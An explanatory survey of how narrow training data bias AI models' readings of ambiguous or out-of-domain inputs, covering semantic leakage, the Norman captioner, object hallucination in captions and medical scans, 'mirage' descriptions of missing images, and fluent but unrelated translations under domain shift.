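# How narrow training data shape the way AI models interpret unrelated and ambiguous inputs

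## What it means for training data to shape interpretation

*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes a translation system trained only on medical text. When given the everyday German sentence "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"), the system produced a fluent English statement about how a drug behaves in patients with renal impairment.

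A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to an input. It learns from its training data which patterns are likely, and these patterns affect how it handles every input. They usually help: a speech recogniser trained on plenty of English, for example, can make a good guess at an unclear word. When the training data are narrow, the learned patterns can override the input, or determine the output when the input carries little information. This happens in translation models, image captioners and chat models that developers have trained further on a single topic.

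### How a model gets its expectations

Nearly all current systems use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as training models to learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make that token slightly more probable in future. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Müller and colleagues describe a translation model as a language model of the target language that also depends on an internal representation of the source sentence.

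The expectations come from the way training penalises errors. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. Suppose that an input carries no useful information and that one particular output follows it in 95% of the training examples. If a model gives this output probability q, its average penalty is −0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.95. Training therefore teaches a model to fall back on the frequencies in its training data when the input is uninformative. This is sensible as long as new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

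Developers usually train AI models in stages. In pretraining, they train a model on a huge, varied dataset, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train that model further on a more specific dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on radiological images. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples that share one topic, task or style.

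A model's training domain is the kind of material it learned from, whether defined by topic, source, style or period. The term comes from translation research. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) explains that a domain is conventionally a body of text from a specific source, which may differ from others in topic, genre, style or level of formality. An out-of-domain input is unlike anything in the training domain. The medical translator had learned only from medical text, so it may have lacked the means to process an everyday sentence. A broadly pretrained model that is later fine-tuned on narrow data, by contrast, has already seen millions of everyday sentences. If it still gives them a medical slant, a lack of exposure to everyday language is unlikely to be the reason.

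### Prior and evidence

Two terms make the effect easier to reason about. The prior is how likely the model finds an output or a reading before it takes the present input into account. The evidence is what the present input contributes for or against that reading. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability theory for combining them, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

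The odds of a reading are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence by how much more probable the observed context is under one reading than under the other.

As an invented example, suppose the word "stool" means faeces in 10% of its uses in general text and 95% of its uses in a medical corpus, and otherwise means a seat. One model is trained on each. Both are then given a sentence whose other words are five times as probable if "stool" means a seat. For the general model, the odds of the medical reading are 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, or a probability of about 2%. For the medical model, they are 19 × 1/5 = 3.8, or about 79%. The models give the context the same weight but favour opposite readings because the word's meanings had different frequencies in their training data.

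Probability of the medical reading, by strength of context (invented figures):

| Context in favour of the everyday sense | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 10% | 95% |
| 5 to 1 | 2% | 79% |
| 19 to 1 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.1% | 16% |

In every row the medical model's odds are 171 times those of the general model. But the difference in probability is 85 percentage points when the context favours neither meaning, about 16 when it favours the seat by 100 to 1, and almost zero when the evidence for the seat is stronger still. Someone who tests a narrowly trained model only on clear inputs could easily conclude that its training domain has no influence.

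The example simplifies by giving both models the same likelihood ratio. A model with few sentences about kitchens in its training data may get less information from the word "kitchen", so its ratio would be closer to 1. Müller and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in translation systems, which can seemingly ignore a source sentence when its representation falls outside the range they met in training. Narrow training may therefore both raise the prior and weaken the evidence, and a single wrong output does not show which of the two caused the error.

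The percentages are made up, but domains do shift the meanings of words in this way. Koeling, McCarthy and Carroll (2005), in *Domain-specific sense distributions and predominant sense acquisition*, note that a document's domain strongly influences how often each sense of a word occurs, and that software for telling senses apart falls back on the most common sense when the context is weak. *Issues in Exploiting GermaNet as a Resource in Real Applications*, a study of German autopsy reports, found a strong preference for the medical senses of ambiguous words. The likely sense can also vary between sections of the same report. "Becken", which can mean a pelvis or a cymbal, is more likely to mean a pelvis in the section that lists the findings and a cymbal in the section on the background of the case.

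### How well the arithmetic fits real models

Bayes' rule here describes a neural network's behaviour, without implying that the network stores priors and multiplies odds. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because the system's departures from the ideal show what still needs explaining. Any stronger claim is hard to test on ordinary language because, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true posterior for a natural-language task, so an experimenter cannot tell real Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) accordingly treats the Bayesian answer as a reference to test a network against, and mentions earlier work that found violations in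 language models.

The closest fit comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a certain persona would, for instance a psychopathic one. Then they measured how probable the persona's answer to a new question had become. In some runs they also "steered" the model, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, the values a network computes internally while it processes an input. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and their formula has one term for each influence:

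log posterior odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the persona's starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The exponent makes each additional example count for less. In this account, the examples are evidence, and steering shifts the prior by the same amount for every input. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personas. The formula also predicted well how many examples it would take for the persona to become the more likely source of the answer.

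That is impressive, but the formula has four constants fitted to the data, and it describes averages over many prompts rather than single answers. The questions also allowed only two replies, and steering had no clear effect on some other models.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much weight language models give to evidence. They told nine models, of 8 to 397 billion parameters, about earlier tosses of a coin, either as a full list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as the same evidence. The team then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to measure how many observations its earlier belief was worth. For 64 tosses the figure should be 64, but it ranged from 20 to 53 when the model had seen the list and from 9 to 151 when it had seen the count. The largest model came no closer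 than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the figure was 58 to 67 in either form.

The beliefs in that experiment came from the prompt, so it is relevant to the evidence side of the formula but provides little information about priors from training. It does suggest that an input's wording, as well as its content, affects whether it can overcome a strong prior.

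A model's priors can affect its answer even when the input is unambiguous. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be sensitive to the probability of the answer they have to produce, even on tasks with only one right answer. The paper reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Current models are far better at ciphers, but the likely explanation still applies, which is that when a model extracts the evidence from an input imperfectly, its priors can still influence the answer.

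### Content, sense and disposition

Training data can impose three distinct things on a response. Another hypothetical example is a chat model fine-tuned on reckless medical advice.

Training data shape content when the model brings up the training topic though nothing in the input calls for it. For example, a user asks for a weekend packing list, and the model fills it with tablets and bandages. The renal-impairment translation is another example, since no reading of the German sentence concerns kidneys.

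Sense is the meaning a model gives to an ambiguous input. For example, a user with a slow laptop asks how to get rid of a virus, and the model recommends rest and fluids. The question could be about an illness or malware, and the model chose the wrong meaning.

A disposition is a tendency to act or judge in a certain way across topics. Suppose a model trained on reckless medical advice is asked where to put some savings, and it recommends borrowing money and buying a single stock. The model has carried the recklessness of its training examples over to a question unrelated to medicine.

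Each needs a different test. Counting medical words would flag the packing list but not the investment advice. Detecting a shift in sense requires ambiguous prompts whose intended meaning the tester knows. Detecting a disposition requires questions far from the training topic and someone to judge the answers.

The odds formula can describe content, sense and disposition, but the alternatives differ for each. For content they are possible outputs, for sense they are meanings of the same words, and for disposition they are the kinds of character that might be giving the answer, which is how Bigelow and colleagues treat their personas. A training set might therefore change one set of odds a great deal and leave the others unchanged, so evidence that a topic has spread is weak evidence that an attitude has spread.

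### Themes that leak from the prompt

A stray theme in an answer can come from an irrelevant word in the prompt rather than from a narrow training set. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Given a man who likes koalas, a model completed his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

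To measure this, the team wrote 109 prompts and paired each with a control prompt without the irrelevant word. They counted how often the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to that word than the control answer was. Without leakage, the rate would be 50%. All 13 models exceeded that, with rates from 67% to 78% on one of three automatic measures of similarity. Human judges broadly agreed, putting one of the models at 67%.

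In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave the irrelevant trait to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The trait still leaked into the completions of all nine models, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. The presence of a word therefore seems to be enough to cause leakage, whether or not people who like yellow really are a little more drawn to school buses. In a related test, the models guessed that an unnamed person was female 14% of the time when the person was walking down the street, and 35% when the person walked past something stereotypically feminine, such as a cosmetics store.

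More capable models still have this problem. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories. But when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was shown two stories, it picked the one it had written with a given secret word 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tone can leak as well as theme. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) found that an unrelated sentence about losing one's keys can darken the tone of whatever the model writes next.

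The two studies found opposite trends with model size. Köprü and colleagues saw less leakage of tone in the larger models of a family, while Holtzman and West found no leakage of theme in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and a great deal at 70 billion. They measured different things, and Köprü and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion, so neither trend is safe to generalise.

In the odds formula, a model affected by a leaking word treats that word as evidence, although its likelihood ratio should be 1. Narrow training instead changes the prior, which applies whatever the prompt contains. Both effects depend on training data, because a model can only link koalas with eucalyptus if its training data did. An experimenter can separate them by deleting the suspect word. If the theme disappears, it came from the prompt. If it stays, the experimenter can then give the same prompt to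 a model with different training. A medical answer to a question that mentions a nurse could have either cause, so experiments on the effects of training need prompts that don't contain the training theme.

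## Image captions: pictures described in the training set's terms

An inkblot is a nearly ideal prompt for testing how training data shape a captioning program's interpretations, because it contains no words and no recognisable object. In 2018 researchers at the MIT Media Lab gave inkblots to Norman, a captioning program trained on descriptions of violent deaths, and it captioned them as violent deaths. The press covered the demonstration widely. How much it shows depends on how captioning programs work and on what the researchers put into this one.

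### How a captioner chooses its words

A captioner has two parts. The encoder, usually a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns the picture into a set of numbers called features. The decoder is a language model that writes the caption one word at a time. The probability of each word depends on the features and the words so far.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares several captioners that differ in how the picture reaches the decoder. In the simplest design, the image features only set the decoder's starting state. Other designs supply them again at every word, or let the decoder give some regions of the picture more weight than others.

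Bayes' rule splits the score of each word into two parts:

log P(word | earlier words, picture) = log P(word | earlier words) + log [P(picture | earlier words, word) / P(picture | earlier words)]

The first term after the equals sign is the caption prior, which is how likely the word is to follow the same opening in the training captions. The last term is the evidence from the picture. If the picture makes no word more likely than another, that term is zero for all of them, and the decoder writes whatever the training captions make likely. The prior can also concentrate on fewer words as the caption grows. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a captioner that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. After "broccoli and a", "fork" is a good guess even without the picture.

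### Norman

Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan named their captioner after Norman Bates, the killer in Alfred Hitchcock's film *Psycho*. According to the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, they trained it on captions from a section of the discussion site Reddit that documents people's deaths. For comparison they used a standard captioner that had learned from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Both programs then captioned Rorschach inkblots. Fortune (2018) and ZDNet's *Meet Norman, the world's first 'psychopathic' AI* (2018) printed these pairs, among others:

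| Standard captioner | Norman |
|---|---|
| "a black and white photo of a small bird" | "man gets pulled into dough machine" |
| "a person is holding an umbrella in the air" | "man is shot dead in front of his screaming wife" |
| "a black and white photo of a red and white umbrella" | "man gets electrocuted while attempting to cross busy street" |

Some reports misdescribed the training. Rolling Stone's *MIT Scientists Unveil First Psychopath AI, 'Norman'* (2018) said that the team exposed the program to the forum's violent images. In an email quoted in HuffPost's *MIT Creates Psychopath AI By Making It Look At A Reddit Forum*, the researchers said that for ethical and technical reasons they "only utilized captions of the images". The Association of American Universities' *Meet Norman, the World's First Psychopath AI* reproduces a project note saying that these captions were "later matched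 with randomly generated inkblots".

It is unclear whether the captions were matched with inkblots during training or only in the test. If the team trained Norman on captions paired with random inkblots, the images carried no information about the captions, so Norman would have learned to rely on caption frequencies. If the captions trained only the decoder, the forum data still contained no pictures paired with descriptions of their contents. In either case, Norman does not show a prior overriding evidence, because the forum data gave it no way to learn how images relate to descriptions.

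Norman's makers told Motherboard that it wrote about death because death was "the only thing it ever saw" (Motherboard's *We Asked MIT Researchers Why They Made a 'Psychotic AI'* (2018)). That is probably right, but it makes the result less surprising, since a model trained only on captions about death would presumably describe a wedding photograph or a blank page in the same way. The project also published selected pairs instead of rates, so nobody can tell how often Norman wrote about something else, or whether its captions depended on the inkblot at all.

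The standard captioner is a less neutral comparison than the coverage suggested. Birds and umbrellas are among the 80 types of object that MSCOCO labels, and an inkblot contains neither. A "black and white photo of a red and white umbrella" contradicts itself, as one would expect from a program that strings together stock phrases from its training captions. Both programs described the inkblots in terms of their training sets, but only Norman's training set was alarming. The word "psychopath" implies a disposition, but the captions show only content, because nobody asked Norman to make a choice or a judgement.

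### Objects that are not in the photograph

Ordinary photographs provide a fairer test, because they do contain evidence. Rohrbach and colleagues trained captioners on MSCOCO and tested them on other MSCOCO photographs, so the pictures were clear and came from the training domain. They looked for object hallucination, which means that the caption names something absent from the picture. Their metric, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with those that people had outlined in the picture or mentioned in their own captions. It comes in two versions:

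CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Depending on the captioner, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of these objects. For nearly every captioner, the most common one was a dining table, which frequently followed the words "sitting" or "top". The absent objects also tended to appear late in the caption, on average at the sixth word of nine.

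These patterns suggest a strong caption prior, but the team also tested for one directly. They trained a language model on the captions alone and another model to predict objects from the picture alone. When a captioner named an absent object, they could check which of the two would have made the same mistake. They then removed parts from one captioner step by step. The full captioner named an absent object in 10.8% of its captions. After they removed the features that record where things are in the picture, it did so in 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more also made errors more like the language model's.

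This is much better evidence than Norman. The training captions stayed the same, but as the mapping from picture to words got worse, the model relied more on its text prior. Similarly, one captioner's errors early in training resembled those of the text-only model and its later errors resembled those of the picture-only model, so it seems to have learned to write plausible captions before it learned to describe pictures.

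One captioner's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs showed pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. Training the same captioner with a method that directly rewards similarity to human captions raised its score on that measure from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Longer descriptions have more room for mistakes, so the paper's per-caption rates are not comparable with those from 2018.

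An image-labelling model may also report an object because of the surroundings in a picture. Janelle Shane (2018), who writes the blog AI Weirdness, found that Microsoft's image-labelling service reported sheep in photographs of empty green hillsides. It also misidentified real sheep in unusual circumstances, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep dyed orange as flowers. Shane inferred from these mistakes that most training photographs labelled "sheep" also contained grass, so the network had learned to treat grassy landscape as a sign of sheep. In the odds formula, this means the training set had given the background too large a likelihood ratio, which could lead the model to report sheep in an empty field and miss a real one in a kitchen. Shane was collecting funny mistakes, so the examples don't show how common the errors were.

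### Tumours that depend on the training mix

Showing that the training data are responsible requires varying them while keeping everything else fixed. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) did this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. In image translation, a network turns one kind of picture into another. Theirs turned Flair brain scans into T1 scans, which show the same brain with different contrast.

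CycleGAN, one of their three methods, does not need matching pairs of scans. A generator produces T1 scans from Flair scans, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real T1 scans. The generator is trained to produce scans that the discriminator classifies as real. If every real T1 scan in the training set contains a tumour, the discriminator can easily identify a healthy-looking output as fake, so the generator learns to add tumours. CycleGAN also requires that a reverse translation recover the original scan, but this does little to prevent added tumours, because the generator can hide the information needed for recovery in its output.

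The team kept the Flair scans half healthy and half with tumours, and varied the share of tumours among the T1 scans from 0% to 100% across eleven levels. They trained their other two methods on matched pairs, so the share changed in both the T1 and Flair scans. They trained 33 models, tested each on 300 new scans, and used a separate classifier to decide whether the translated scans contained tumours.

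CycleGAN produced more translations with tumours as the share of tumour scans in its training set rose. It added tumours to healthy brains and removed them from diseased ones. L1, the method that least followed the training mix, penalised only the difference between each pixel and the corresponding pixel in the true T1 scan. It failed clearly only when its training set had no tumours, which left it unable to draw them. Trained only on tumour scans, it could still translate healthy brains, probably because those scans also show plenty of healthy tissue. A narrow set of pictures can therefore still have variety within each picture.

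An inkblot contains almost no information, but these input scans showed whether a tumour was present. CycleGAN's outputs contradicted that evidence because the model was trained to produce images that looked typical of the target collection. The result is limited because the scans were synthetic and the classifier was right only 80% of the time. However, the changes are visible in the pictures, and the team had the true T1 scans for comparison, so the result does not depend on the classifier alone. A later review of cancer imaging, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), agrees that translation trained on matched pairs is more stable but notes that it probably still produced some hallucinations.

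### Answers in the labels of the fine-tuning set

Norman and CycleGAN learned their task from the narrow data. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, start from broad training, so researchers can use them to study how narrow fine-tuning affects a model that already has broader knowledge. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, an early model of this kind. Its image encoder passes features to an adapter, which converts them into a form its language model can process alongside the question.

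The team fine-tuned LLaVA on one set of labelled pictures at a time, then asked it to classify pictures from other sets using labels listed in the prompt. After training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, LLaVA responded to a photograph of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." After training on CIFAR-10, whose ten labels include "ship" and "airplane", it called aircraft carriers ships 75% of the time and airplanes 25% of the time, although the prompt gave a different list of labels. It called African hunting dogs dogs in 62% of cases and deer in 24%.

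"Ship" is the closest of CIFAR-10's labels to an aircraft carrier, so the picture still influenced the choice of label. But fine-tuning had largely limited the options to those labels.

The accuracy figures support this reading. After three passes of training on the digits, which updated both the adapter and the language model, LLaVA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 57% to 7%. This strict scoring counts answers like "The airplane is 8" as wrong. When the team instead picked the permitted label that most resembled each answer, the fine-tuned model scored 62%, against 68% for the original. The second method can give credit to nonsensical answers, but it suggests that LLaVA could still recognise most of the pictures and had mainly lost the ability to give a usable answer.

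The harm from narrow data depended on which parts of the model the team trained and for how long. Training only the adapter for one pass through CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on two other datasets with a hundred labels each, from 35% to 47% on one and from 14% to 35% on the other. Zhai and colleagues think this light training helped the model connect visual features with words. One pass through the digits had no such benefit and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. The variety of the training pictures probably matters, since digits have little in common with photographs of animals and vehicles.

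### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Current models are far better at reading pictures, but leading models of late 2025 still described pictures they had not been given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without supplying any image. It counted a "mirage" when a model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models did this more than 60% of the time on average, and most reached 90% to 100% when given extra instructions of the kind that testers often add to benchmark questions. Speech recognisers can similarly produce text for silent audio.

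When Gemini 3 Pro invented medical images, its diagnoses leaned toward disease. The team asked it to describe and diagnose images it had not been given, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, together outnumbered them.

These models had trained on a very broad range of topics, so narrow subject matter can't be the cause. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that the training data are narrow in another way, because every question about a picture comes with the right picture.

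Their starting point is that a model can do well in training without using the picture. The best model that ignores it has an average penalty only I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model that uses it. This quantity is the information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. For many questions it is small. In the team's own test set, at least one of five models could answer 46% of the questions correctly without the picture. (If Norman's captions were matched with inkblots at random, the quantity was zero.)

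The other step concerns what happens when the picture is missing. Training never penalises any response to that situation, because it never occurs. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no picture) = Σ P(answer | question, picture) × P(picture | question)

The sum runs over possible pictures, and P(picture | question) works as a prior over what the picture would have shown. Medical images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the imagined ones so often show disease. This is plausible, but it assumes an averaging that nobody has observed inside a model. A simpler explanation for part of the slant toward disease is that a request for a diagnosis already suggests there is something to diagnose.

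Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High scores on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model reads X-rays.

Their comparison of two prompts is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told that the image was missing and to guess than when given only the question. The team takes this as a sign that the model operates in two different ways, one of which uses subtler patterns in the questions. The instruction to guess may instead have simply made the model less careful, and the team acknowledges that it did not identify the mechanism.

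### Medical questions about the wrong picture

A mirage is easy to recognise when there is no picture, but when there is one, a single answer is not enough to tell whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives to the same question without the picture, though a match is only indirect evidence that the model did not use the picture.

Swapping the picture is a stronger test of whether a model uses it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports results for 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others used the X-ray, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced it with one that had the opposite label. A medical model given only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems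 that also received the X-ray. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points to a likely source of such shortcuts. In chest X-ray datasets, certain question phrasings almost always go with the answer "yes".

In those tests the replacement was still a chest X-ray. The closest parallel to Norman would be a model trained only on medical images and then shown a holiday photograph. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on general models. They took questions from ten domains, including X-rays, pathology, documents and video frames, and showed each with a blank picture, a wrong picture from the same domain, or a picture from another domain. In one case, an unmodified model given an unrelated picture and a question about a lesion found in a colonoscopy picked "Dome-shaped elevation" from the options.

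They also fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples. The three middle columns of the table give the share of answers that treated an unsuitable picture as if it supported the question. The last column gives the share of suitable pictures for which the model wrongly declined to answer.

| Fine-tuning examples | Blank picture | Wrong picture, same domain | Picture from another domain | Wrongly declined |
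|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and blank pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Fine-tuning only on correct pictures almost eliminated the model's ability to detect when a picture did not fit. Its accuracy on correct pictures rose from 49% to 56% during the same training, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The examples covered ten domains, so a narrow topic probably does not explain the loss. Every training question could be answered from its picture, and the model kept answering when later questions could not.

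Training the model to decline one kind of input did little for others. After training on blank pictures, it declined to answer about them but still accepted 92% of wrong pictures. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct pictures also helped little, leaving the overall acceptance rate for unsuitable pictures at 77%. Training on the full mixture lowered that rate to 6%, but the model then declined to answer about 22% of suitable pictures.

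An AI judge produced these figures, and human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the mirages it flagged, so the true rates are probably lower. The human labels still ranked the models they covered in the same order. Increasing model size also helped. On a separate test set, the overall rate without extra training fell from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 28% with 72 billion.

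## Translation and speech recognition when the input says little

Translation allows a more controlled test than captioning, because researchers can train versions of the same program, each on one kind of text, and give them all the same sentence. Unlike Norman, translation programs learn from matched pairs of inputs and outputs, so they can learn how the output depends on the input.

### How a translator can ignore its source

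The probability that a neural translator gives to a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

log P(translation | source) = Σ log P(token | source, earlier tokens)

Each term depends on the source sentence and on the translation so far, but the formula does not require the output to account for every source word. If the internal representation of the source carries no usable information, the translation model writes fluent text resembling its training data, like a captioning model given an image that provides no evidence for one word over another.

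The older statistical method is less prone to this. A phrase-based system splits the source into short phrases, looks up their translations in a table built from the training data, and arranges the results using a language model. It must process every phrase before finishing, and it copies words it doesn't know into the output.

### One sentence, five training domains

Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a statistical German-English system on each of five domains (law, medicine, software documentation, the Koran and film subtitles), and another pair on all the data. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the neural score, then the statistical score.

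| Tested on | Trained on law | Trained on medicine | Trained on software | Trained on the Koran | Trained on subtitles | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| Medicine | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 | 45.1 / 42.2 |
| Software | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 | 35.3 / 44.7 |
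| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 17.9 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 | 26.4 / 20.8 |

The two methods scored similarly within the training domain, but the neural system scored lower in 17 of 20 comparisons outside it. The amount of text does not explain this pattern by itself. The Koran corpus had 9.8 million words, three times as many as the software corpus, but the neural system trained on it was almost useless in other domains. The system trained on subtitles did best in other domains, and its corpus was by far the largest and probably also the most varied.

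The systems gave these translations of a line from the subtitles, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"):

| Trained on | Neural | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Sughum gravecorn." | "In order to implement dich Schaue." |
| Medical | "EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002" | "Schaue by dich around." |
| Software | "Switches to paused." | "To Schaue by itself." |
| Koran | "Take heed of your own souls." | "And you see." |
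| Subtitles | "Look around you." | "Look around you." |

Three of the neural systems produced text that would fit their training domain: the title of an agency document, a description of a software function and a religious exhortation. The law system failed differently, with output that is not English. Most of the failed statistical translations are just as unhelpful, but the reader can tell from the leftover German words that something went wrong, which is not apparent from a fluent sentence like "Take heed of your own souls".

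A translation model can also ignore its source because it has had too little training. Koehn and Knowles trained English-Spanish systems on fractions of a 386-million-word corpus. With 1/1024 of the corpus, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into Spanish text about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. At that size, it scored 1.6 BLEU, while the statistical system scored 16.4. With 1/64 of the corpus, the neural system translated the headline almost correctly. It seems to have learned to write plausible sentences before it learned to translate, like the captioner whose early errors resembled those of a text-only model.

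### Fluent but unrelated translations

BLEU cannot distinguish a clumsy translation from an unrelated one, so Müller and colleagues had people read the outputs. They trained a newer type of neural network and a statistical system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested both on the other four domains. By then the neural system had caught up, averaging 11.7 BLEU outside medicine to the statistical system's 11.8.

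The main author rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. The sample included human translations as a control. The team counted a translation as a hallucination if its content was inadequate but its English was at least partly fluent.

| | Medical sentences | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2% | 2% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
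| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |

This comparison suggests that the architecture matters as well as the data, because both systems learned from the same sentence pairs and had almost the same BLEU scores. Narrow data harmed both systems. The rater found 57% of the statistical system's out-of-domain translations inadequate, and 84% of the neural system's. But the statistical system mostly produced broken English, while the neural system often produced fluent English about something else. On the Koran, 36% of the neural translations were fluent, compared with 2% of the statistical ones.

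A neural system trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on the same four test sets, so the low scores were due at least partly to the training data and not just to hard sentences. Unknown words explain only part of the problem. About 20% of the words in the software test were missing from the medical training data, slightly more than in the Koran and subtitles tests, yet the medical system scored far better on software.

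One author did all the ratings, but *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) reports nearly the same result with two other raters: hallucinations in 33% to 35% of out-of-domain translations and 1% to 2% of medical ones.

### Where a translation goes wrong

Some of these translations start out correctly. One of Müller and colleagues' test sentences states that Turkish production equals 1.3% of Chinese production. Their medical system wrote that it "is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug makers use these cells to produce medicines, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical text. Wang and Sennrich's system translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The words "Do not" are right, and the rest is a warning from a drug leaflet.

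Wang and Sennrich tested whether the opening of a translation has this much influence. They measured the probability their medical system gave to each token in correct translations of out-of-domain sentences and in random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations had a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the source does little to correct the system once it has made a wrong start.

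They attribute this partly to how translators learn. During training, the earlier tokens always come from a correct translation, so the model learns to rely on them. In use, they come from the model itself and may be wrong. Further training that scored the model's own translations as a whole cut hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. Müller and colleagues achieved a similar reduction, from 35% to 29%, by training their system to recover the source sentence from its own translation.

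A translation model normally keeps several candidate translations as it writes and outputs the most probable one. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number of candidates from 1 to 50, the hallucination rate rose from 27–28% to 37–39%, so the hallucinations were not a result of too limited a search. A wider search is better at finding high-probability outputs, and for unfamiliar sentences those outputs were more often unrelated to the source.

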